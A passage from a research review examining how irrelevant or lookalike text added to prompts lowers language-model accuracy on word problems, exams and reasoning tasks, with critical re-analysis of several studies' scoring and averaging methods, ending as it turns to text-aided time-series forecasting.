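where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Their measure of reasoning, called missing step, takes each step of the correct solution, finds the most similar step in the model's solution, and reports the worst match. Both scores fell as the stories grew, and informativeness fell more. The researchers concluded that longer text harms comprehension more than reasoning.

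I would not put much weight on the drop in informativeness, because a good solution to the mother's problem doesn't mention the sunshine or the chocolate cake. As the story gains such details, a solution that rightly ignores them becomes less similar to the problem, so its informativeness falls even if the model has understood everything. The researchers' hand check of 50 wrong answers from the fourth round is better evidence. The model had extracted the conditions incorrectly in 23 of them and reasoned incorrectly in the other 27, so errors of comprehension and reasoning were about equally common.

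### Adding one sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) kept the original wording of each problem and inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the question, which avoided the risk of a bad rewrite. They built the sentences from templates and checked by hand that none of them changed the answer. Combining 100 problems with many of these sentences gave 58,052 test questions, of which they used 4,000. They tested two OpenAI models from 2022, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

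With a step-by-step prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of those with an added sentence, while text-davinci-003 solved 80.0% and 68.4%. Code-davinci-002 solved only 6% of the problems every time, no matter which sentence was added. This share is low partly because each problem appeared about 40 times and one miss counted as failure.

The drop for code-davinci-002 is probably somewhat larger than the added text alone would cause. The researchers used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and the same model and prompt scored 60.3% on an unselected set of GSM8K problems. Some of the chosen problems must have been solved by luck, and almost any change of wording could have made the model fail them.

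Because the templates varied one feature at a time, the study can also show which kinds of added sentence lowered accuracy most. In a problem about a girl named Jeanne who is buying fairground tickets, an on-topic sentence might give the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, while an off-topic one might give somebody's shoe size. The sentence could mention either a stranger or a character's relative or neighbour, and its number could be within a factor of ten of the numbers in the problem or far outside that range. The table gives accuracy in percent with the step-by-step prompt.

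| Added sentence | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On topic | 63.1 | 63.3 |
| Off topic | 80.7 | 72.9 |
| Repeats a character's name | 68.3 | 68.7 |
| Names a stranger | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| Number of similar size | 70.2 | 67.2 |
| Number of very different size | 74.6 | 69.6 |

Topic mattered most for both models. Shared names lowered accuracy by 8 points for code-davinci-002 and made no real difference for text-davinci-003. Plausible numbers did slightly more harm than implausible ones. Most templates contained a number, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a sentence without one would have done less harm.

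Levy and colleagues found nearly the opposite with much longer padding, where extracts from unrelated books usually did more harm than paragraphs from similar questions. The two findings could both hold if models easily mistake a short sentence on the same topic for one of the problem's conditions, while thousands of tokens of unrelated prose make the conditions harder to find.

The mistakes also differed in kind. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence mentions that a neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months. With one type of prompt, the model treated 10 months as the life of the soap and answered $960. With the step-by-step prompt, it never used the number 10 but failed to divide by two and answered $96. A distractor can therefore cause an error even when the model doesn't use its number in the calculation.

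### Statements that look like conditions

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For a further set, called NoOp because the extra statement calls for no operation, they added a remark that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

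The researchers also made a set with two additional conditions that affect the answer, such as a discount on bills over $10. This set is a useful comparison because its problems are longer and need more steps. Accuracy is in percent.

| Model | Basic problems | Two more conditions that matter | One statement that does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
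| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |

Every model in the table did worse with one useless statement than with two useful conditions, so extra length and extra steps cannot explain the fall. The paper's headline drop of up to 65% is Phi-3-mini's loss relative to the original GSM8K questions. Its loss relative to the basic template problems, which are the fairer comparison, is 63 points.

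GPT-4o and o1-preview followed longer chains of conditions quite well but were bad at deciding which statements belonged in the chain. This supports a narrower claim than the one Mirzadeh and colleagues make, which is that language models match patterns from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The researchers plausibly suggest that models learn to use every number because school problems in the training data mostly contain only the information needed. Eight worked solutions to the same question, without the useless statement, did not restore accuracy in most of the models they tried.

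Some of the questions are also odd enough to mislead a person. One asks how much Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Another asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. People usually assume that a speaker mentions things for a reason, so a pupil might well try to use the inflation rate. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not report how people did on these questions. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of children and some adults, so a fair standard for models is probably a little below 100%.

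### Filling the prompt with documents

In *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025) at MIT tested thirteen models on GSM8K questions with four kinds of addition. The largest was a mix of Wikipedia pages, financial statements and news articles that filled up to 90% of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in. The smallest was a pointless instruction, such as putting a colour name before every adjective. The third kind added a few harmless details to the story, and the fourth combined these details with a pointless instruction.

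The documents sharply lowered most models' scores. The ten models that the researchers could test this way lost an average of 55.9 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 62.5, and Gemma 2 27B lost 83.9. OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, lost only 3.6. Each test had 56 questions, so o1-preview answered two fewer correctly and GPT-4o answered 35 fewer.

The test's design makes the exact figures hard to interpret. The prompt put the question first, then introduced the documents as context that "you may find useful". The documents were not useful, and this wording encourages a model to use them. After tens of thousands of tokens, a model may no longer treat the arithmetic question as its task, which is a different failure from reasoning incorrectly about the eggs and omelettes. Models with larger windows also received more text, so a comparison between models is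 partly a comparison of window sizes.

The harmless details are closer to the purchase-timing study's high-context prompt, and they reduced accuracy far less, by an average of 7.0 points across all thirteen models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B lost nothing. Chatziveroglou and colleagues drew a fresh random sample of 56 questions for each experiment, so differences in difficulty between samples add noise. For a model with accuracy near 90%, a gap of up to about 11 points between two such samples could easily be chance, and only Llama 3.2 3B and Mixtral 8x22B lost more than that. Still, none of the thirteen improved, so a small average loss is probably real.

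That test was also easy, because each model wrote its own details from a few examples and the added text could include help. In the paper's example, a woman who eats a three-egg omelette every morning becomes a fitness enthusiast who wants a protein-rich start to the day, and the new version ends with a hint to consider her daily consumption and the number of weeks. The researchers observed that some of the additions prompted models to reason step by step.

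GPT-4o lost nothing when the extra text described a person's habits, but it lost 32 points when the text was an irrelevant statement that looked like a condition. Of these additions, that kind of statement also hurt o1-preview the most, lowering its score by 15 points, compared with 4 points for a context window full of documents. A remark that five of the kiwis are small is harder to recognise as irrelevant than a financial report.

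### Wrong path or wrong sum

When a model gets a problem with distractors wrong, it may have used the wrong facts or miscalculated with the right ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a test that can distinguish these errors. Each problem starts as a graph, a set of quantities joined by arrows that show which quantity depends on which. A program identifies the quantities needed for the answer, which form the correct path, and then adds distractor quantities that connect to the path or stand alone. Templates turn the graph into sentences.

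In a small example, one campus has 3 branches of a supermarket chain, a science park has one more Zion Market than that, and the campus has four times as many meat markets as the science park has Zion Markets. The question asks for the number of meat markets. The distractors are a second campus with 4 supermarkets and a seafood shop whose count is the sum of three other numbers. To keep the arithmetic easy, each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 5, so 4 × 4 equals 1.

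Because the program knows the correct path, it can mark every step that a model writes:

- Path accuracy is the share of problems in which the model uses all the quantities it needs and no others, whether or not its arithmetic is right.
- Step accuracy is the share in which every calculation is also right.
- Answer accuracy is the share in which the final number is right, however the model got there.

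The gap between path accuracy and step accuracy is the share of problems in which the model chose the right facts and miscalculated.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on 100 problems for each combination of path length and number of distractors. Accuracy fell in all six as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, going from 1 distractor to 15 cut the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta from 43% to 19%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy stayed fairly high. Part of this gap comes from the marking, because a model that works out the seafood shop's count and then ignores it fails on both path and step accuracy even if its final answer is right. Guessing also raises answer accuracy a little when there are only five possible answers.

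The researchers describe the error rate as growing roughly in proportion to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and the exponent δ rises with the number of steps, from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five for Grok-3-Beta. The five-step exponent doesn't fit the accuracies above. The error rate rises from 57% to 81% as m rises from 1 to 15, which implies an exponent of about 0.13, and an exponent of 0.49 would take the error rate past 100%. Distractors may still reduce accuracy more on longer problems, but the formula doesn't reliably predict how much more.

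The clearest separation of the two kinds of error, choosing the wrong facts and miscalculating with the right ones, comes from a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, that the researchers trained on problems without distractors. On new problems of the same kind, with up to 15 steps, it got every step right 82% of the time. With distractors, it chose the right facts in 41.3% of problems (path accuracy) and got every step right in 35.9% (step accuracy). It miscalculated with the right facts in only 5.4% of problems, so about nine in ten of its failures came from choosing the wrong facts. A model with a billion parameters is tiny by current standards, and the proportion may be different in larger ones, but the result is consistent with the kiwi example.

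### Questions about time

Word problems are useful because they have definite answers, but they rarely require a model to keep track of when things happened, as a purchase forecast does. Two studies of stories and time support different conclusions.

The 2025 study *How LLMs Comprehend Temporal Meaning in Narratives*, by de Langis, Park and colleagues, removed the story instead of lengthening it. It used 16 short stories written by linguists for experiments on people. Each contains an event in one of two forms, such as "Lena ran down the stairs" or "Lena was running down the stairs". Only the first means that she reached the bottom. After the story, a model judged whether a phrase such as "Lena downstairs" was true. The researchers tested GPT-4o and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, with 30 wordings of every prompt so that no result would depend on one phrasing.

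The models did about as well as people when the event was complete. When it was still in progress, they judged the phrase "Lena not downstairs" correctly 18% of the time, against 71% for people. The researchers suspected that the story was interfering, since stories rarely describe their main events as still in progress, so they repeated the test with only the one sentence. Accuracy on unfinished events rose in some models and fell in others, but it stayed low. Removing the story had the strongest effect on phrases containing "not".

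An average over the seven models would have hidden most of this. Removing the story changed the answers but did not consistently improve them. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because the paper's statistical appendix gives an average accuracy of 46% for completed events, while its main results put it near 88%. The sample of 16 stories is also small. Unlike a detail such as shoe size, the story had some bearing on the question, because a reader could reasonably use the rest of the plot to guess whether Lena had arrived.

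In the other study, a story helped models put events in order. Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang (2024), in *Narrative-of-Thought*, gave models a goal and a jumbled list of events and asked which events come before which. Their method has the model retell the events as a short story in a sensible order, then read the ordering off the story. The prompt also includes five solved examples with stories that GPT-4 wrote. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of a model's stated orderings that are correct with the share of the correct orderings that it found.

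| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Story first, no model stories in the examples | Story first, with model stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.5 | 28.5 | 32.2 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 24.7 |

These scores are averages over three collections of events, which cover everyday tasks, news topics and how-to articles. Without the method, GPT-3.5 scored 45.7 and GPT-4 scored 50.3. Retelling alone produced most of Llama 3 8B's gain, helped Mistral 7B a little, and didn't help Gemma 7B, presumably because its own stories were too poor.

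In this method, unlike the other tests, the model writes the story, which contains the answer in another form, much as a summary statistic restates what the purchase gaps already imply. It may be easier for a model trained on many stories to order events within a story than to list the orderings directly. Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of example story. Short, plain, factual ones worked best, while scene-setting and figurative language made the results worse. The final ordering did not always match the story; in a sample of 600 outputs from Llama 3 8B, the two agreed about 73% of the time, as judged by GPT-4 with some human checks.

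## Benchmarks that add irrelevant text to questions for recent models

Most of the models in the word-problem tests date from 2022 to 2024. Two 2026 studies tested newer models with irrelevant text, and their main results conflict. In *Lost in the Noise*, Seongyun Lee and colleagues report that average scores fell by 8% to 81%. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that overall accuracy usually changed little, although results on some individual questions changed a lot. The two groups used different text, tasks and averaging methods, which explains much of the conflict.

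### Documents, chats and lookalike text

Lee and colleagues built a benchmark called NoisyBench from 2,766 questions in eleven existing datasets. Three datasets ask about retrieved documents and three test reasoning. Another three look for social bias or for unwanted attitudes such as a wish to survive. In the last two, the model acts as a customer-service agent and uses software tools. Each question appears in four versions:

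- alone;
- after 100 random documents;
- after 20 random conversations between people and chatbots;
- after lookalike text, which shares the question's topic and style but doesn't help to answer it.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the lookalike text, and a model then checked that the text neither changed nor revealed the answer. The retrieval datasets already included misleading documents. Most of the additions were longer than 12,000 tokens, but those for the mathematics questions were much shorter.

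All seven models write out reasoning before they answer, and the researchers set reasoning effort to high where that setting was available. The table gives scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong school students.

| Model | No added text | Random documents | Random chats | Lookalike text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 70.0 |
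| gpt-oss-120b | 93.0 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 76.0 | 69.8 | 69.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.7 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56.0 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 41.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 26.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro lost between 4 and 6 points on AIME 2025, or one or two of its 30 problems. The three smallest models lost more. DeepSeek R1 lost 35 points when lookalike text was added, but that text barely lowered the scores of the larger Gemini and OpenAI models on this dataset.

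The scoring rule makes these numbers harder to interpret. For datasets like this one, the researchers used pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. A model that solves a problem on half its tries scores 99.6% on it, so added text lowers the score noticeably only when it makes the model fail almost every time. The customer-service tasks instead require every one of several attempts to succeed. With eight attempts, a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80% would cut such a score from 43% to 17%.

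### Where the large average falls come from

When lookalike text was added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over the eleven datasets fell by 38%, far more than its mathematics score did. The biggest drops were on two sets of questions about documents (84.0 to 33.0 and 87.3 to 37.4), logic puzzles (70.2 to 35.2) and customer service for a shop (74.8 to 25.2). A document that only seems to answer a question is more misleading than irrelevant, so part of the drop reflects how much a model relies on the text it retrieves.

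*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a large base model, describes a similar result. When the model was given factual questions with related documents that lacked the answer, its scores fell by 30–40% compared with no documents. The prompt also contained four solved examples whose documents did support their answers, which could reasonably lead a model to look for the answer in the text.

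The way Lee and colleagues average the scores enlarges most of the big falls. They use the harmonic mean, which for n scores x₁, …, xₙ is

$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\dots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A very low score has a very large reciprocal, so it dominates the sum of reciprocals used to calculate the harmonic mean. If a model scores 80 on two tests, both its ordinary mean and its harmonic mean are 80. If one score drops to 20, the ordinary mean falls 37.5% to 50, and the harmonic mean falls 60% to 32. The next table shows some of the published falls recalculated with an ordinary mean.

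| Model and added text | Fall in harmonic mean | Fall in ordinary mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, random documents | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, lookalike text | 30.3% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, lookalike text | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, random documents | 64.2% | 25.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, lookalike text | 80.6% | 44.7% |

The smallest fall is about the same with the harmonic mean or an ordinary average, because no single score collapsed. The largest fall comes mostly from the shop task, where the small DeepSeek model's score dropped from 10.2 to 0.8. That one score supplies 72% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, the fall is 45%, which is still very large, but this 8-billion-parameter model could barely do some of the tasks to begin with.

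Lee and colleagues also cite the wrong result for one of their stronger claims, that random text alone is enough to make models misaligned. They point to Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on a test of social bias, but 60.5 is its score with lookalike text. The model scored 90.0 with random documents and 84.0 with random chats.

### Ten thousand tokens of invented words

Zhang and colleagues wanted text that could not bear on any question. They generated a vocabulary of 10,000 random letter strings, such as "grfogdm" and "cfkywa", and removed any that resembled common English words. They then built ten passages of 10,000 tokens each and placed them before questions from four benchmarks:

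- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects;
- GPQA, graduate-level science questions;
- Humanity's Last Exam, very hard questions written by experts;
- SimpleQA, short factual questions.

The evaluation used 190 questions from GPQA and 500 from each of the other datasets. Models answered with reasoning turned off, or at its lowest setting if it couldn't be turned off.

Let s_ij be the probability that a model answers question i correctly after reading passage j, and s_i0 the probability with no passage. With M passages, the average change on question i is

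$$\Delta_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}$$

Averaging Δ_i over all N questions gives the ordinary change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Instability averages the size of the change and ignores its direction:

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

Worst-tail degradation is the average loss on the worst-affected K% of questions. Sort the changes so that Δ₍₁₎ is the most negative, and let m be K% of N, rounded up:

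$$\mathcal{W}_K=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\Delta_{(\ell)}$$

Zhang and colleagues set K to 10. Suppose a model answers ten questions, and the passages lower its success rate on one from 90% to 40%, raise it on another from 30% to 80%, and do not affect the other eight. Overall accuracy does not change, instability is 10 points, and worst-tail degradation is 50 points.

Chance alone makes both measures positive. The researchers estimated each success rate from 20 answers without a passage and 20 with one (two for each of the ten passages). On a question that a model gets right half the time, the success rates from two sets of 20 answers differ by about 13 points on average, even when the prompt is identical. Instability includes every such difference, and worst-tail degradation selects the questions where chance lowered the success rate most.

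To estimate this noise floor, the researchers simulated an experiment in which the passages have no effect. They drew both the "without" and the "with" answers at random from the 20 real answers that the model gave without a passage, then calculated the two measures. They repeated this 1,000 times and subtracted the average results from the observed values. For gpt-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, chance accounted for about half of the raw effect. Instability was 4.6 points and the floor was 2.2, which leaves 2.4. Worst-tail degradation was 20.6 and the floor was 10.6, which leaves 10.0.

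The subtraction probably removes slightly too much from the instability figures. Where a passage has a real effect, noise sometimes pushes in the opposite direction, so it inflates the measured change less than where the true effect is zero. To check the worst-tail figures, the researchers chose the worst questions using half of the answers and measured the loss on the other half. On MMLU-Pro, this gave slightly higher figures for all eight models, with gpt-5.5 at 12.0.

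The table gives the corrected results for MMLU-Pro, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without passage | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| gpt-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
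| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

The accuracy of gpt-5.5 changed by at most 0.9 points on any of the four benchmarks. Average accuracy changed more for other models, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gaining 8.5 points on GPQA and DeepSeek-V4-Pro losing 5.9 on SimpleQA. Mistral Large 3's success rate on the worst tenth of questions fell by about half in three of the four benchmarks.

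One of the flips was on a question whose answer is 22 / 2 + 9. Without a passage, gpt-5.4 first chose the option "19", then calculated 20 and corrected itself. With a passage, it also started with "19", but then wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and kept that answer. But on a question about which vowel lacks a vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z, which isn't a vowel, without the passage and correctly chose E with it.

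The researchers selected questions on which gpt-5.4's success rate changed by more than 20 points, then had another model compare right and wrong answers and label the mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, calculation errors made up 61.6% of the errors the passages added and 36.8% of those they removed. Answering a different question from the one asked made up 6.3% of the added errors and 21.1% of those removed. The percentages are consistent with 38 questions that got worse and 19 that got better, with five comparisons for each. If those counts are right, the passages added more than three times as many calculation errors as they removed. This evidence is limited because both sets of questions are small and a model labelled the mistakes.

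The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes on the same questions averaged 0.00. The changes weren't random, since those measured on two halves of one model's answers correlated at 0.73 on average. Models changed more on questions they were already unsure of, but their uncertainty didn't predict whether the passage would help or hurt. Developers therefore can't reuse one model's list of fragile questions for another.

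### Why the results differ

| | NoisyBench | Invented-word test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added text | Real documents, real chats, generated lookalikes | Random letter strings |
| Likeness to the question | Low to high | None |
| Tasks | Retrieval, reasoning, attitudes, customer service | Exam and factual questions |
| Models | Seven, all from 2025 | Eight, mostly from 2026 |
| Reasoning | On, with high effort where possible | Off, or at the lowest setting |
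| Scoring | Mostly at least one success in several tries | Share of 20 tries that succeed |
| Correction for chance | None reported | Noise floor subtracted |

The two studies have one model and one benchmark in common, since Rodionov and colleagues, who put Shakespeare before mathematics problems, also tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA. Zhang and colleagues ran the model at low reasoning effort, which explains the lower starting score in the first row.

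| Added text | Score without it | Score with it | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented words | 63.4 | 61.3 | −2.1 |
| Random documents | 78.2 | 75.3 | −2.9 |
| Lookalike text | 78.2 | 73.2 | −5.0 |
| Random chats | 78.2 | 65.9 | −12.3 |
| Shakespeare's plays | 78.3 | 57.6 | −20.7 |

Random documents and invented words lower scores by about the same amount, so the two main studies' results are similar for these kinds of text. Random chats lower scores much more. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found the highest instability of any text they tried when they replaced the invented words with 20 earlier questions and answers. Earlier conversations may disturb the answer more because they have the same form as the task. The drop in score when Shakespeare's plays are added is harder to explain, since nothing in them resembles a science question. The model's reasoning shrank from 10,762 tokens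 to 3,711, but it scored lower than the low-effort version did with no added text. Differences in prompts and scoring may account for some of the gap.

Several other 2026 studies varied how closely the added text resembled the question, and most found that resemblance matters more than length. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, with and without a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed. The passages had a median length of 37 words and lowered average accuracy by 12.3 points. Accuracy fell for 37 of the models and rose by 0.2 points for the other, Claude Sonnet 4. These short passages lowered average accuracy far more than 10,000 meaningless tokens usually did in the invented-word test. Part of the reason could be that the economics problems are harder than most exam questions.

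Akimitsu also had a judge model grade the written solutions. The share whose reasoning matched the correct solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. The share whose final answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%, so most wrong answers came with a coherent derivation.

*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests whether an added sentence does less harm if it contains no number, a question Shi and colleagues' templates left open. Filler containing digits lowered scores by 6.7 points when the model answered directly and by 5.2 when it reasoned step by step. Filler without digits made no detectable difference. Statements written to look like conditions of the problem, like the one about undersized kiwis, lowered scores by roughly 10 points in both settings.

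In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) held the number of distractors fixed and varied only how closely they resembled the target problem. The five open models they tested did worse on mathematics problems when the distractors shared the topic but needed a different operation. They did much worse on analogy puzzles when each distractor illustrated a competing rule. Similarity made no difference when the question named the people or objects to follow, because the names showed which facts were relevant. Similar distractors therefore seem to do harm mainly when the question doesn't make clear which material is relevant.

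Lee and colleagues also found evidence that added text does more harm when it resembles the question. They sorted their added texts into five groups by similarity to the question, and accuracy fell from the least similar group to the most similar. The groups mix random and generated text, so this is partly a comparison between kinds of text. In a cleaner test, they combined different kinds of text while keeping the total length constant, and the mixtures that included text resembling the question did more harm than the mixture that didn't.

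Irrelevant text that resembles the relevant text does not always reduce accuracy. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) adds irrelevant rules to a four-step logic problem. Most of the open models tested stayed accurate with 32 extra rules, and several still scored 100% with 128. The relevant rules form a connected chain, so a model that follows the chain doesn't need the others.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

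Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning partly protected models against irrelevant text. When they raised gpt-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, its loss of accuracy on MMLU-Pro shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6, and its instability and worst-tail degradation fell sharply. Raising effort from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. At high effort, calculation errors had largely disappeared, but the model still sometimes answered the wrong question or applied the wrong rule. Asking gpt-4.1 to think step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 points to 1.3 and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4.

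Lee and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning harms accuracy. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks. With lookalike text, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark they examined. Without it, longer answers were less accurate on logic puzzles and the social-bias test, but more accurate on one retrieval task and on customer service.

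Zhang and colleagues changed a setting and compared results on the same questions, whereas sorting answers by length shows only a correlation. A model that has made a mistake is likely to write more, so a long answer may be a result of the error rather than its cause. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports a related pattern in ordinary questions. On questions a model could solve only some of the time, accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average length of a correct answer, and fell for much shorter and much longer answers. Length made little difference on easy and very hard questions. Lee and colleagues' results show that lookalike text strengthens the link between long answers and wrong ones, but not that stopping the model earlier would have prevented the errors.

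Rodionov and colleagues tested whether models do better on the Shakespeare prompts when made to reason for longer. The plays had mostly cut the checking that a model does after it has an answer. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the reasoning after it by 36%. The researchers then added the sentence "Wait, let's check everything again." to finished reasoning. This raised accuracy a little, and raised it more when they also removed the plays for the re-check. On Olympiad problems, Gemma 4 31B rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and to 71.8% with them removed, compared with 72.7% when it had never seen them. Qwen3.5-27B recovered less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% with them removed, compared with 74.5% when it had never seen them.

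The unrelated plays also shortened models' reasoning, while the most similar distractors in NoisyBench lengthened it, apparently because the models were examining useless material. Extra reasoning is therefore more likely to help a model that has stopped checking too soon than one that is already spending its effort on the wrong material.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) shows how this second kind of failure happens. Its prompts say something like "You have an apple and an orange", add up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, every model was close to perfect. As the researchers raised the reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. Because the researchers set the budget themselves, this is better evidence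 that longer reasoning lowers accuracy than a comparison of answers sorted by reasoning length. In its written reasoning, the model considers the simple answer and then goes back to the probabilities, as if it had to use everything in the prompt.

With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer, when it chose the length itself. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget, which again suggests that length was partly a symptom rather than a cause. OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, and even did better with a larger budget when the irrelevant statements were snippets of code.

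In another version, Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. One mentions the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and then asks how many rooms there are. Extra distractors raised o3's accuracy on these questions, probably because they hid the resemblance to the puzzle and the model stopped trying complicated solutions. On Shi and colleagues' word problems, which contain an added sentence, the models kept high accuracy however long they reasoned, so that older test is no longer very informative about reasoning models.

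It is unclear whether reasoning models resist irrelevant text better than other models. Akimitsu found that models that reason by default lost 11.4 points to the red herrings, models that can reason but don't by default lost 12.8, and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9. These differences are within the range of chance, and Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. However, the models that reason by default started from a higher score, so they lost 17% of their correct answers, compared with 31% for models with no reasoning mode. Reasoning models were also less likely to repeat the same wrong answer when asked again. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* also has mixed results. DeepSeek R1 14B, a reasoning model, dropped to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules, while Gemma 3 27B, which has no separate reasoning stage, stayed at 100% with 128.

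### Predicting grades from personal details

One of Gema and colleagues' tests is much closer to the purchase forecasts, because it asks for a number and the extra details are true facts about a person. The prompt lists a student's daily hours of study, sleep and exercise, their stress level and similar facts, and the model predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Hours of study correlate at 0.73 with the real grades. Most of the other details are only weakly related to the grades, so an accurate prediction depends on giving each detail the right weight.

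The researchers tested nine models on predicting the grades of 500 students. With no examples in the prompt, larger reasoning budgets increased the error of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini. They reduced the error of Qwen3-32B, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 were flat or too noisy to show a trend. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed hours of study. As its budget grew, they followed study hours less and sleep and stress more, which sound relevant but predict grades less well.

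They then put 8 or 16 other students in the prompt, each with their real grade. Every model's error fell, and for eight of the nine models the size of the reasoning budget stopped mattering. In their written reasoning, models looked for the most similar students and started from those students' grades. The purchase-timing prompts had no such examples, so those models had to guess how much three years of loyalty or a Sunday purchase should change a forecast.

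## Time-series forecasting with accompanying text

The models that predicted students' grades improved once they could see other students with known grades. A time-series forecaster always has something similar, the earlier values of the quantity it is predicting. A time series is a quantity measured at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity use or weekly sales. The forecaster uses the past values, and sometimes text, to predict a run of future values, such as the next 48 hours.

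Time-series forecasting has the strongest evidence that accompanying text can help. It also has the best controls, because several teams have tested the same forecasting tasks with the right text, with no text, and with text written for another case.

### Two ways of combining text and numbers

*Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for forecasting with text into prompting and aligning. Prompting puts the numbers and the text into one prompt, and a language model writes out the future values. Researchers usually repeat the request, often 25 times, and treat the answers as a probability distribution.

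Aligning uses a purpose-built forecasting network:

$$p(z_{\text{future}}\mid z_{\text{past}},x)=g\big(\psi(\phi_z(z_{\text{past}}),\phi_x(x))\big)$$

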